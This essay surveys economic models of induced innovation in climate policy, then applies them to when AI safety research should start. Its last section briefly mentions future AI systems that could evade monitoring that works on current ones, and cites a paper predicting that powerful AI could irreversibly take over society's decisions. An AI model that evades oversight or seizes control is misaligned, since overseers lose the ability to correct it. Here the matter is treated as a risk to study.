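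Buonanno, Carraro and Galeotti (2003) assumed nearly the opposite. In their model, a single stock of knowledge both lowers emissions and makes the whole economy more productive. Research on cleaner boilers would therefore also help hospitals and banks, so a carbon tax can speed up growth. They found that innovation significantly lowers the cost of abatement. Popp argues that the American data support neither their assumption nor Nordhaus's, although his estimate is too imprecise to rule out Nordhaus's.

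Goulder and Schneider (1999) included crowding out in a model of the American economy with separate industries for fossil fuel and alternative energy. Induced innovation made a 30 per cent cut in total emissions nearly a quarter cheaper. Under a fixed carbon tax, however, it raised the cost of the policy, before counting environmental benefits, because firms cut emissions further than they would have without innovation. Modellers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether innovation lowers costs, depending on whether they fix the emissions target or the tax.

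Sue Wing found a large benefit from innovation even though total research fell. In his model of the American economy, a carbon tax raises production costs and reduces output, so industries have less money for research. Knowledge then grows more slowly, which lowers income. But the tax also changes which industries can use existing knowledge most profitably. For example, engineers who design control systems for oil refineries might design them for wind farms instead. Knowledge moves between industries and replaces other inputs within them, and together these changes offset most of the economic loss from the tax.

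Sue Wing's result is a better argument for taxing carbon than for starting research early. The benefit comes mainly from using knowledge differently, and the tax itself encourages firms to do that.

### When there is a clean alternative to fossil fuel

In ENTICE, research mainly helps the economy use less fuel. Popp's second model, ENTICE-BR, adds a carbon-free energy source that the world can expand without running out, such as wind or solar power. Economists call this a backstop technology. Its price falls as knowledge about it, H_B, grows:

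price = initial price / H_B^0.4

Each doubling of H_B lowers the price by 24 per cent, since 2^(−0.4) is about 0.76. This resembles a learning curve, except that the price falls only if somebody pays for research.

There were no good estimates of the backstop's initial price, so Popp tried $400, $1,200 and $2,000 for the energy equivalent of one ton of carbon. At $1,200, adding the backstop at a constant price raises the gain from the best policy from $1.88 trillion to $2.15 trillion. Letting research lower the price raises the gain to $2.31 trillion. Much of this research would happen without climate policy. The extra research that the policy causes, including research on using less fuel, raises the gain by 6.8 per cent, so having any alternative to fossil fuel is worth more than the induced research.

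The backstop makes a greater difference under the strict policy, which holds emissions at their 1995 level. That policy costs the world $8.2 trillion without a backstop, but produces a small net gain with one that starts at $400. Some backstop research now replaces research on saving fuel instead of research in other parts of the economy, so crowding out does less harm.

The backstop does not lead Popp's planner to cut emissions much sooner. The planner abates slightly less when research responds to the policy, because fossil fuel will become obsolete earlier, so burning more of it in the meantime costs less in the long run. Goulder and Mathai's planner postpones some abatement for a similar reason.

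Research alone is not enough either. In Popp's model, subsidizing both kinds of energy research without taxing carbon produced trivial gains, consistent with Schneider and Goulder's result for subsidies.

Models with learning by doing usually show much larger savings. The savings are 42 to 72 per cent in Manne and Richels's model, and Popp cites a model by Gerlagh and van der Zwaan (2003) in which learning triples the welfare gain. He argues that such models exaggerate the benefits because they omit crowding out. They include the cost of buying clean equipment while it is still expensive, but they count each dollar spent this way as a dollar of ordinary investment, whereas a dollar of lost research would be worth four. They also usually include several alternatives to fossil fuel, so part of the gain attributed to learning may come from having those alternatives.

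Crowding out explains only part of the gap. In ENTICE-BR, with a backstop that starts at $2,000, induced innovation adds 6 per cent to the gain with 50 per cent crowding out and almost nothing with complete crowding out. Without any crowding out, it adds between 12.2 and 30.5 per cent, depending on whether energy research can expand. Even the highest figure is well below those from the learning models. Learning also saves much less when old equipment takes a long time to replace, as in Manne and Richels's 2004 model.

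Popp's model may underestimate how quickly clean technology can improve. Without climate policy, its backstop becomes only 4 to 8 per cent cheaper between 1995 and 2025, depending on the initial price. The prices of wind and solar power fell far more than that, though this does not show that policy caused the fall.

### Why research follows the leading technology

In ENTICE, the best policy hardly changes when research can respond to it. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) reached a very different conclusion by letting scientists choose between clean and dirty technology. In that model, most research goes to whichever technology is already ahead, a pattern economists call path dependence, so clean technology has more catching up to do if a government waits.

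The model has a fixed number of scientists. Each works on machines for either the clean or the dirty sector, and a success raises the quality of one machine by a fraction γ. The average productivity of a sector, A, grows according to

A(now) = (1 + γ × η × s) × A(before)

Here η is the chance that a scientist succeeds and s is the share of scientists who work in that sector. A scientist who succeeds in the more advanced sector starts from a better machine and so produces a better one. That sector also sells more, so the market for the invention is larger. But its product is cheaper, which gives scientists a reason to work in the other sector.

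How these forces balance depends on the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs, ε. If scientists are equally likely to succeed in either sector, the model's equations imply roughly that

profit from clean research / profit from dirty research = (A_clean / A_dirty)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

where α is the share of production costs that goes on machines. Suppose α is one third, ε is 3, and clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology. The exponent is then 4/3, and clean research earns only about 40 per cent as much as dirty research. Scientists choose dirty technology and move it further ahead, which makes clean research still less attractive. To reverse their choice, a government would have to make clean research about 2.5 times as profitable as it is.

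Delaying support for clean technology can postpone the day it catches up with dirty technology by more than the delay itself. Suppose dirty technology is twice as productive as clean, and a sector's productivity grows by 2 per cent a year when all the scientists work in it. If the government moves the scientists from dirty to clean technology today, clean technology catches up in about 35 years, and clean research then becomes the more profitable choice without further help. If the government waits ten years, dirty technology will be 2.44 times as productive, and catching up will take about 45 years from then. The ten-year delay therefore postpones catching up by twenty years. The subsidy must also be larger, since clean research would need to become 3.3 times as profitable.

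Acemoglu and colleagues emphasize that delay holds back income growth as well as adding to the damage from pollution. While clean technology is catching up, scientists are improving machines that produce only a small part of the economy's output, so incomes grow slowly. Delay makes the catch-up longer, which adds more years of slow growth.

Path dependence is strong in Acemoglu and his colleagues' model partly because of how new knowledge builds on old. In Popp's model, ENTICE, a field with half as much knowledge as another has a growth rate about 38 per cent higher for the same research spending, so it tends to catch up. In Acemoglu and his colleagues' model, two fields with the same number of scientists grow at the same rate, regardless of how much knowledge each already has. Doubling the number of scientists also doubles a field's growth rate, whereas doubling research spending in ENTICE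 produces only 13 per cent more new knowledge. A large early shift of researchers therefore achieves much more in their model than in Popp's.

Learning by doing can also create path dependence, even if no scientist chooses where to work. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz proposed in 1969 that experience improves the technique a firm uses and similar ones, but not very different techniques, an idea Acemoglu (2014) discusses in *Localized and Biased Technologies*. A country that burns coal becomes better at burning coal. A model in which only clean technology improves with experience omits this, so it understates how hard it is for clean technology to catch up.

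### When temporary support is enough

If clean and dirty inputs replace each other easily, support for clean technology can end once that technology is far enough ahead. Scientists then choose clean research because it is more profitable, and buyers choose clean products because they are cheaper. Acemoglu and colleagues consider easy substitution the most realistic case. They expect renewable energy to be a very good substitute for fossil fuel if people can store and transport it efficiently.

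Being somewhat substitutable is not enough, because better clean technology has two opposing effects on dirty production. It takes customers away from dirty products, but it also makes the economy larger, which increases demand for everything. Once clean technology is well ahead and all research is clean, the model's equations imply that dirty production changes in proportion to

A_clean^(1 − (1 − α)ε)

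If α is one third and ε is 3, the exponent is −1, so doubling clean productivity halves dirty production. If ε is 1.2, the exponent is 0.2, and the same doubling raises dirty production by about 15 per cent. The threshold in this example is an ε of 1.5. Below that value, pollution keeps growing even after clean technology has overtaken dirty technology, so the government has to intervene permanently.

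If ε is below 1, clean and dirty inputs are complements, so using more of one increases the need for the other. For example, the clean input might be electric motors and the dirty input the coal power they run on. Improving the motors would increase demand for coal power, and research would tend to go to whichever of the two was further behind. In this case, Acemoglu and his colleagues conclude that only an end to long-run economic growth can prevent an environmental disaster.

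In the model, a disaster occurs when environmental quality falls to zero. Dirty production lowers this quality, which otherwise recovers at a fixed rate. By assumption, welfare falls without limit as quality approaches zero, so preventing a disaster is worth any loss of consumption. Popp's planner instead weighs additional warming against additional consumption. Path dependence explains why waiting makes the transition longer, but the claim that governments must intervene at all also depends on how bad the modeller assumes the damage to be.

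Like Nordhaus, Acemoglu and his colleagues assume complete crowding out, since every scientist who moves to clean technology leaves dirty technology. They still find strong reasons for acting early. In Nordhaus's model, energy research displaces work that would have made the whole economy more productive, whereas in theirs, clean research displaces work that would have kept dirty technology ahead, so losing that work helps the transition. The case for acting early therefore depends on which research is displaced, as well as how much.

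The best policy in Acemoglu and colleagues' model combines a carbon tax with subsidies for clean research. The tax reduces pollution now, and the subsidies change what scientists work on. A tax alone could do both, but it would have to be much higher and would distort the economy more. In an earlier version of the paper, they add a second group of countries and find that action by rich countries alone may be enough to prevent a global disaster if clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes.

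Subsidies alone can also redirect research successfully in Acemoglu and his colleagues' model, although Popp found them nearly useless in ENTICE-BR. This may be partly because Popp reports the subsidy result for a backstop that starts at $2,000, where its elasticity of substitution with fossil fuel is only 1.6. When the backstop starts at $400, the elasticity is 8.7. Clean energy then takes over by itself, and the world warms less without any climate policy than under Popp's strict limit. Popp considers the $400 case too optimistic because it makes research respond to energy prices much more strongly than it has in the past. Acemoglu and his colleagues think a high elasticity is plausible, so the two sides disagree about both how well clean energy can replace fossil fuel and how research works.

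Scientists in the model by Acemoglu and his colleagues can also change fields immediately. In practice, a combustion specialist may need years to become an expert in batteries. Slow retraining would lengthen the transition and give governments a reason to start moving researchers before they need the results. The 2024 model by Grubb, Lange and colleagues, which favours strong early action, combines path dependence with slow replacement of equipment.

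The main assumptions affect early research and early abatement differently:

| Assumption | Where it appears | Effect on early action |
|---|---|---|
| Energy research displaces an equal amount of other productive research | Nordhaus | Gives little reason for additional early research |
| Energy research displaces half as much other research | Popp, ENTICE | Favours slightly more early research, with almost no change in abatement |
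| Research for climate policy also raises productivity elsewhere | Buonanno, Carraro and Galeotti | Strengthens the case for early research |
| Knowledge can move easily between industries | Sue Wing | Makes a carbon tax less costly, with no special need for early research |
| Research can make a carbon-free energy source cheaper | Popp, ENTICE-BR | Favours early research but slightly less early abatement |
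| Experience lowers costs without displacing research | Manne and Richels; Gerlagh and van der Zwaan | Can favour early use of clean technology, especially when planned early cuts are small |
| Equipment is slow or expensive to replace | Schwoon and Tol; Manne and Richels (2004) | Favours early abatement but makes learning less important to timing |
| Research follows the leading technology, and clean inputs replace dirty ones easily | Acemoglu and colleagues | Strongly favours early but temporary support for clean research |
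| Research follows the leading technology, but substitution is limited | Acemoglu and colleagues | Favours early action that continues permanently |

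## Did early support make clean technology cheap?

There is strong evidence that higher energy prices and government policy lead firms to invent more clean technology. It is less clear how much such support reduced the cost of solar power, wind power and batteries, because their output grew steadily for decades while knowledge of every kind also grew. Some technologies, including nuclear power, spread quickly without becoming cheaper.

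### Appliances in the Sears catalogue

In *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999), Newell, Jaffe and Stavins tested Hicks's idea on household appliances. Working mainly from Sears catalogues, they recorded the price, capacity and energy use of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters sold in the United States between 1958 and 1993. For each type of appliance, they estimated how much more a model cost if it used less energy, and how this extra cost changed with time, energy prices and regulation.

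Higher energy prices had no clear effect on how fast the appliances improved overall. They made energy efficiency cheaper relative to other features in air conditioners, but not in water heaters. They also led manufacturers to sell more of the efficient models they already knew how to make.

Newell and colleagues then simulated what would have happened between 1973 and 1993 if energy prices had stayed at their 1973 level, or if the government had set no efficiency standards. Over that period, the price of electricity rose by 24 per cent relative to manufacturers' costs, and the price of gas by 69 per cent. The contributions below are in percentage points, and they do not add up exactly because the effects interact:

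| Product | Rise in average efficiency | Due to energy prices | Due to standards | Due to neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners | 29.7% | 8.2 | 7.1 | 12.7 |
| Central air conditioners (to 1988) | 58.9% | 16.1 | No standards yet | 36.8 |
| Gas water heaters | 11.2% | 5.1 | 7.6 | −1.1 |

Energy prices thus account for between a quarter and a half of the improvement. The estimate for room air conditioners has a standard error of 5 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. For central air conditioners, more than 60 per cent of the improvement came from neither prices nor standards. Newell and colleagues call this part autonomous, but they note that some of it may have come from government-funded research, which they did not measure.

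Some of the induced improvement came from manufacturers dropping their least efficient models rather than inventing better ones, and the standards seem to have worked mainly in this way. Giving buyers better information may have mattered too. Energy prices had almost no effect on the efficiency of room air conditioners until the government required labels showing energy use, and a strong effect afterwards. However, the efficiency of central air conditioners responded strongly to energy prices without labels, so something else may also have changed.

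### What patents show

Patents give a more direct measure of invention. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) studied American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 11 energy technologies. He measured each technology's share of all successful domestic patent applications, so that a general rise in patenting would not look like a rise in energy research. He also used citations in later patents to estimate how useful the existing knowledge was to inventors.

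Popp estimated a long-run elasticity of 0.354, which is the basis for the research response in the ENTICE model. It implies that if energy prices doubled, an energy technology's share of patents would rise by about 28 per cent. Because Popp measured shares, we cannot tell from his result whether high prices produced additional inventors or drew existing ones away from other work.

Inventors responded quickly to higher energy prices. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) reports 10 American solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975, as the first oil crisis raised prices. Popp estimates that more than half of the full response to a price rise comes within five years.

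Patenting also faded quickly. In most of the technologies it peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns to research within a single field. Later inventors became less likely to cite each new energy patent, which suggests that the new patents gave them less to build on. This is a reason to be cautious about front-loading, because a government that spends most of its research money in a few years may get less for each dollar than one that spreads it out.

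Popp also estimated what the inventions were worth in 13 energy-intensive industries. The median patent saved $14.5 million in energy in the long run, while firms spent about $2.25 million on research for each patent. Induced innovation accounted for about a third of the change in energy use after a price change. Popp warned against applying these figures to other industries, where there is less energy to save.

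Policy can influence what people invent as well as how much. Before 1990, American law required most new coal power stations to install scrubbers that removed 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide. Inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but did not make them remove more, since the law did not reward it. A 1990 law introduced tradable pollution permits, which rewarded any reduction. Popp found fewer scrubber patents after that, but the new inventions improved removal. In 1995, the first year of permit trading, power companies installed 11 scrubbers that removed at least 95 per cent.

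Comparing firms makes it easier to separate the effect of prices from a trend that affects everyone. In *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) tracked individual car-industry firms' patents across 80 countries over several decades. When firms faced higher fuel prices, including tax, they patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less internal combustion technology. Some of the new clean invention therefore probably replaced dirty invention, which is the kind of crowding out that helps the transition in Acemoglu's model.

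Aghion and colleagues also found path dependence. Firms tended to keep patenting the kind of technology they had patented before, and other inventors' work influenced them in the same way. This supports the mechanism in Acemoglu's model but doesn't show that the mechanism is as strong as he and his co-authors assumed.

Another of their assumptions, that scientists can switch immediately between dirty and clean technology, looks doubtful. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, found that very few inventors hold patents in both clean and dirty energy. They estimate that if the price of natural gas rose by the cost of the climate damage from burning it, clean patenting would increase by about a third in the medium run.

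### The fall in the cost of solar power, wind power and batteries

A patent can be commercially worthless, so more patenting does not guarantee cheaper energy. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collects cost records going back as far as 140 years. The costs of solar power, wind power and batteries fell by roughly 10 per cent a year after inflation for several decades up to 2020. Solar power became more than a thousand times cheaper after its first commercial use in 1958.

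These figures imply rough learning rates. Solar output grew by an average of 44 per cent a year over thirty years. If cumulative output grew equally fast, it doubled every 1.9 years, and a 10 per cent yearly fall in cost comes to about 18 per cent per doubling, close to the 20 per cent that Goulder considered typical of new technologies. Wind output grew by 23 per cent a year, so the same rough 10 per cent fall gives wind a learning rate of about 30 per cent. Wind's rate is higher because its output doubled less often for the same yearly fall in cost, so it does not show that wind producers learned more from experience.

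The models that governments used to plan climate policy projected a much slower fall. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of the cost of solar power systems between 2010 and 2020, made by nine modelling teams. On average, the teams expected costs to fall by 2.6 per cent a year, and none expected as much as 6 per cent. The actual fall was 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate would have cut costs by 23 per cent, whereas the actual rate cut them by 80 per cent.

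Many of these models included learning curves, but modellers also limited how fast clean technology could spread and set floors on its cost, as Manne and Richels had done. Solar power repeatedly became cheaper than the floors allowed. The models underestimated technical progress, but this does not show that policy caused that progress, because autonomous progress could also have been faster than the modellers expected.

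### How the passage of time can look like learning

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argued that economists cannot separate learning from autonomous progress in such records, so those who fit learning curves to them will tend to overestimate learning.

The reason is simple algebra. If both kinds of progress are at work, then approximately

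yearly percentage fall in cost = h + b × g

Here h is the fall that would have happened anyway, g is the yearly growth of cumulative output, and b is the exponent in the learning curve. An economist who attributes the whole fall to experience divides it by g and gets b + h/g, which overestimates b whenever h is above zero. If output grows at a steady rate, many pairs of h and b fit the record equally well, so more years of the same data do not help separate them.

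Suppose a technology becomes 4 per cent cheaper each year regardless of what anyone buys, and another 10 per cent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative output. If cumulative output doubles every three years, cost falls in each three-year period to 0.96³ × 0.9, or about 80 per cent, of its earlier level. A product that initially costs $100 costs $79.6 after three years, $63.4 after six and $50.5 after nine. These costs lie exactly on a learning curve with a rate of 20.4 per cent, about twice the true rate of 10 per cent.

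The curve will predict costs perfectly as long as output keeps growing at the same pace. It goes wrong when a government uses it to decide whether to speed up production:

| Growth of cumulative output | True cost after nine years | Cost predicted by the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | $69.3 | $100.0 |
| Doubles every three years | $50.5 | $50.5 |
| Doubles every 18 months | $36.8 | $25.5 |

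Speeding up production to one doubling every 18 months saves $13.7 per unit by year nine. The fitted curve predicts a saving of $25, nearly twice the actual saving.

Lower costs also cause some of the growth in output, because people buy more solar panels when the panels become cheaper. A learning curve treats all of that growth as a cause of lower costs.

Way and colleagues' results illustrate the difficulty. They discuss two forecasting methods, one in which cost falls with cumulative output and one in which it falls by a fixed percentage each year. The two were about equally accurate in tests on past data. Way and colleagues mainly used the output-based method because it fits the intuition that greater effort produces greater results. They acknowledge that costs fall because of things that go along with cumulative output, such as research, and not because of output itself.

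They still make a strong case for replacing fossil fuels quickly. In their main forecasts, a fast transition has about an 80 per cent chance of costing less than keeping the present energy system. The expected saving, before counting climate damage, is about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent and $5 trillion at 5 per cent. Their conclusions were similar when they assumed costs fall with time alone. Much of the saving comes from spending less on fossil fuel, so switching quickly to clean energy that is already cheap can be worthwhile even if the switch induces no innovation. But this does not show whether governments were right to pay for solar power when it was still expensive.

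### Looking for evidence of cause and effect

One way to answer Nordhaus is to find cases where output grew for reasons other than falling costs. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) used war production as a natural experiment of this kind in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* In the Second World War, governments ordered weapons because they needed them to fight, whether or not the weapons had become cheaper. Abrupt rises and falls in orders also help to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time.

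The patent studies use fuel prices in a similar way. Advances in solar technology did not cause the oil crisis of 1973, so the rise in solar patents that followed is good evidence that prices induce research. The patent studies avoid much of the problem Nordhaus identified, but they measure inventions rather than the cost of solar panels.

*Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems* (Grubb, Drummond and colleagues, 2021) tried to combine the two kinds of evidence by reviewing more than 200 papers with original data. In industry, electricity and transport, nearly all the statistical studies found that higher demand for clean technology increased patenting, whether the demand came from energy prices, carbon prices or policies supporting particular technologies. For almost every technology studied, costs fell as cumulative investment grew.

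The reviewers accepted that learning curves alone do not test for cause and effect, and they also drew on case histories and studies that break a fall in cost into its parts. They concluded that causation ran mainly from large-scale deployment to lower cost, at least while a technology still needed support to compete. In Carbon Brief's *Why the low carbon transition may be much cheaper than models predict* (2021), they made the more modest claim that policies to induce innovation had been "a clear factor" in the success of low-carbon technology.

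The modest claim is easier to defend. Michael Grubb, an author of the review, had argued since the 1990s that early abatement makes technology cheaper, so he might be expected to read the evidence favourably. But Popp, whose own models give induced innovation a small role, was also an author. The larger problem is that showing which way causation mainly runs does not show how large the effect is. In the example above, experience accounts for just under half of the yearly fall in cost, which a government could reasonably call a major cause. If the government relied on the fitted curve, however, it would still overestimate the benefit of its programme by more than 80 per cent.

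The review also does not settle how much of the credit belongs to research. Grubb and colleagues left out studies that looked only at publicly funded research, and did not try to weigh research against demand. The history of solar power in Japan suggests that the two are hard to separate. According to a talk summarised by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies, costs there fell only slightly during basic research and development, and fell rapidly only once significant funding went into applied research. Larger factories, devices and installations all helped to reduce the costs of other renewable technologies.

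A learning curve attributes savings from both scale and experience to cumulative output. The difference matters for timing because savings from scale don't always require experience. If solar panels are cheap because factories are large, a country that starts late can build a large factory straight away. But if they are cheap because engineers spent thirty years correcting mistakes, somebody had to start early.

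Private firms might not have developed clean energy quickly without support. Energy suppliers have traditionally spent less than 1 per cent of their turnover on research, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in information technology and pharmaceuticals. Grubb and colleagues explain that a new phone can sell at a high price because it does something new, but electricity from a solar panel is the same product as electricity from coal. A new energy technology therefore has to compete on cost from the start, when its cost is usually highest.

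That support was often expensive. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported in 2013 that capital subsidies and feed-in tariffs, which guarantee producers a price for renewable electricity, were among the most expensive ways of reducing emissions. These policies may still have been good value if they also made later solar panels much cheaper for the whole world, but how much of the fall in cost they caused remains uncertain.

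### Technologies that did not become cheaper

Nuclear power shows that rapid growth does not guarantee lower costs. In the 1970s its output grew about as fast as solar and wind have in recent decades, but its costs rose. The National Academies' summary cites reactors in the United States and France as cases of "negative learning", in which costs increase with experience. Way and colleagues estimate that replacing fossil fuels mainly with nuclear power would cost about $25 trillion more than keeping the present system, at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent.

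Carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide and stores it underground, did not become cheaper either, despite fifty years of commercial use in oil production. Adjusted for inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago. Companies became much better at finding and extracting these fuels, but had to use deposits that were harder to reach.

Way and colleagues say that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant, but Grubb and colleagues found falling costs for almost every technology they covered. The difference may come partly from method, because Grubb and colleagues' review relies on studies that control for other influences on cost. The choice of technologies may also matter. Researchers can draw a long learning curve only for a technology that people keep buying, and people are more likely to keep buying one that is getting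 cheaper. Way and colleagues chose solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water) partly because these technologies had strong records of progress.

A government deciding what to support in 1975 did not have those records. It might have chosen solar power, or equally nuclear power, which was growing quickly. The learning rate of solar power therefore overstates what the government could have expected from a technology picked in advance, even if experience caused the entire fall in solar costs.

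## Does the argument carry over to AI in theory?

The climate argument applies best to safety research and least well to slowing AI development. A formal model from November 2026 also supports early safety work, although two of its three reasons concern the value of computing power rather than the growth of knowledge.

### Matching AI policy with climate policy

A company or government that wants to act early on AI safety can fund research, apply safety measures to the systems it already has, or slow the development of more capable ones. The climate models give different advice about each:

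| Early action on AI | Climate counterpart | Timing in the climate models |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Energy research | Start at once |
| Safety measures on present systems | Early abatement that brings experience | Do more early if much larger efforts will follow |
| Slowing capability research | Costly abatement | Leave most for later, unless the limit is strict or change is slow |

Safety research resembles energy research because it adds to the stock of knowledge without requiring anyone to stop using the product. Goulder and Mathai's result, applied literally to AI, would mean funding research now and restricting AI less in the meantime.

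A company that monitors its AI agents for misbehaviour prevents some harm today and also learns where monitoring fails. In the two-period climate example, learning from experience justified extra early abatement only if later abatement was more than twice the early amount. The equivalent condition may well hold for AI, since more capable systems will probably need far more monitoring. But the experience also has to apply to those systems. Experience with early solar panels applied to later ones because panels made in 1980 and 2020 work on the same principle, but a future AI system might evade monitoring that works on current ones.

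Slowing capability research means people give up the benefits of more capable AI, much as they give up electricity if a government closes a coal plant without replacing it. Following the climate models would mean leaving most of this sacrifice for later. But while autonomous progress is a reason to postpone emissions cuts, it can be a reason to slow AI capability research early, because this gives safety knowledge longer to grow before dangerous systems arrive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly argued for using the time gained by slower development for safety research.

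### Why restraint does not add up like carbon cuts

Under a fixed limit, avoiding a ton of carbon in 2030 has almost the same effect as avoiding a ton in 2050, because carbon stays in the air for a long time, so a planner can choose when to cut. The risk of an AI catastrophe also accumulates, since each dangerous month lowers the chance of getting through the whole period safely. But slowing down does not reduce the total risk the way a carbon cut reduces total emissions. If training a more capable system is dangerous, training it six months later is just as dangerous unless someone has learned how to reduce the danger in the meantime. People also remain exposed to existing systems during the delay.

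Suppose that training the next system carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and using the present one a 0.5 per cent chance each month. If nobody learns anything, a six-month delay raises the total risk from 10 to about 13 per cent. If safety knowledge halves both risks every eight months, the same delay lowers the total to about 8 per cent, so delay reduces the risk only because of what people learn in the meantime.

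Competition weakens the comparison further. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The size of the possible catastrophe has no effect on when they deploy it. A simplified version shows why. Whoever deploys first wins a prize V if the system is safe, and the other rival gets nothing. With probability q the system causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. A rival who expects the other to deploy compares two outcomes:

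deploy first: (1 − q) × V − q × D

let the other deploy first: −q × D

The difference is (1 − q) × V. D has dropped out, so a worse catastrophe gives neither rival a reason to wait.

This holds only if the other rival would deploy anyway. If both would hold back, waiting avoids D altogether. According to Tan, cooperation can be stable in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where the rivals choose before the race begins, if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first.

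Countries, too, are tempted to leave carbon cuts to others. But a ton that one country avoids still lowers the amount of carbon in the air, unless somebody else burns the fuel. An AI company that delays deployment may prevent no harm if its rival deploys anyway. Safety research suffers less from this problem because rivals can use published results. In Tan's model, the loss to society from premature deployment shrinks as safety research nears completion.

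### When there may be no second attempt

Learning by doing usually involves mistakes. An engineer who makes a poor solar panel can make a better one next year. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that people may not be able to correct their mistakes this way with the most powerful AI systems. They expect such systems to take over society's main decisions, and they do not expect people to reverse the takeover. Alignment would then have to succeed on the first critical try.

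They also distinguish this problem from today's alignment work, which uses human feedback to make language models produce fewer unwanted outputs. They do not expect that method to work on systems powerful enough to take over, a view they call a consensus, though they cite only two authors for it. If they are right, companies learn little about the problem that matters most from safety measures on present systems. Research aimed directly at future systems could still be valuable.

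A deadline also changes the value of research. Cheaper solar panels that arrive ten years late still reduce the cost of the remaining cuts, but an alignment method that arrives after an irreversible catastrophe is worthless. Suppose the necessary research takes ten years and dangerous systems arrive in eight. Starting today would then help only if partial results are useful or somebody slows development by two years. So a deadline strengthens the case for starting early only if the research has a reasonable chance of finishing in time or of being useful unfinished.

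Even unfinished safety research is useful if the danger from AI comes gradually, over many months and many systems, because each improvement lowers the risk a little. But a partial solution may be no better than none if the outcome depends on one decisive test.

### A model of how to divide compute

In the working paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) treats the danger as gradual and asks when an AI company should do its safety research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, then checked the output.

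The model covers one company during what Gan calls a takeoff period, which begins with an AI system that can automate coding and ends with one that outperforms top human experts. The company can divide its compute between serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, customers receive 45 per cent of the compute, capability research 50 per cent and safety research 5 per cent, and the period lasts 18 months. Total compute doubles every six months.

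Gan's regulator divides the compute to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, within two limits. Customers may lose only a set share of the service they would have received during the period (11.5 per cent in the main case), and the company must reach each level of capability no more than 12 months late. Goulder and Mathai's planner instead sets a limit on carbon and minimizes the cost of meeting it.

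Safety research builds a knowledge stock, S, which grows each month by

σ × (½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05))

Here s is the share of compute that goes to safety research, and σ is the productivity of that research, which Gan sets at 0.086. The first ½ is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what the company learns from studying systems already in use, and it corresponds to autonomous progress. The rest has diminishing returns, so raising the safety share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

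Knowledge reduces the hazard, which is the rate at which catastrophes would occur:

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a system of a given capability for a month, and k is the danger of each further step in capability. Knowledge multiplies both by e^(−S), so it lowers them by the same proportion. With 5 per cent of compute in safety research, S grows fast enough to halve all later hazard about every eight months. Gan also assumes that knowledge never becomes obsolete and that the danger ends when the takeoff period does.

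This model has no alignment tax. In it, knowledge makes AI less dangerous but doesn't make an aligned system cheaper to build or run. The model can therefore support early safety research, but not the claim that such research lowers the tax.

### Three forces for early safety compute

Gan's timing result, Proposition 4, compares safety research with customers. The regulator moves compute between them until the last unit is worth the same in either use. Because Gan gives both uses square-root returns, this leads to

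s / i = constant × (A × σ / v)²

where i is the customers' share, A is the hazard still to come, and v measures how much value customers get from a given share of compute. Three forces make the ratio fall over time:

- Less hazard remains, so new knowledge has less to protect against. When A has halved, this force alone has reduced the ratio to a quarter of its original value.
- Total compute grows, so 1 per cent of it serves customers better later on. The same share spent on safety research produces no more knowledge than before.
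- AI models improve, so each unit of compute is worth more to customers. In Gan's scenario its quality rises tenfold over the period.

Only discounting raises the ratio, and at 3 per cent a year it has little effect over 18 months. Growth in compute, net of discounting, lowers the ratio by at least 10 per cent a month. Together with better models, it would reduce the ratio about 70-fold over the whole period if the regulator were free to set any shares. In the simulations, however, Gan sets a minimum safety share of 5 per cent.

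The result concerns the ratio of safety compute to customer compute, so the safety share itself need not fall. If compute were moved out of capability research, safety research could rise from 10 to 12 per cent of the total while customer use rose from 40 to 60 per cent, and the ratio would still fall from 0.25 to 0.20. Even if the safety share did fall, the amount of safety compute could still grow, because total compute doubles in six months.

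Only the first force resembles the argument from induced innovation, in which knowledge gained early has more time to be useful. The other two favor early safety research because customers lose little by giving up compute while there is little of it and models are still weak. The second force also depends on an assumption about how safety learning scales with compute. If the part of safety learning that uses compute grew with the square root of total compute, the effects of compute growth would cancel out.

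Rapid improvement in safety research would favour later work instead. For the ratio to rise, σ has to grow faster than the three forces combined, less discounting. In Gan's scenario, the productivity of safety research would have to grow by more than 5.5 per cent a month, nearly doubling every year. This is a minimum, because it leaves out the remaining hazard and the improvement in models. If productivity rises steadily with AI capability, it has to increase by a factor of more than 3.16 over the period.

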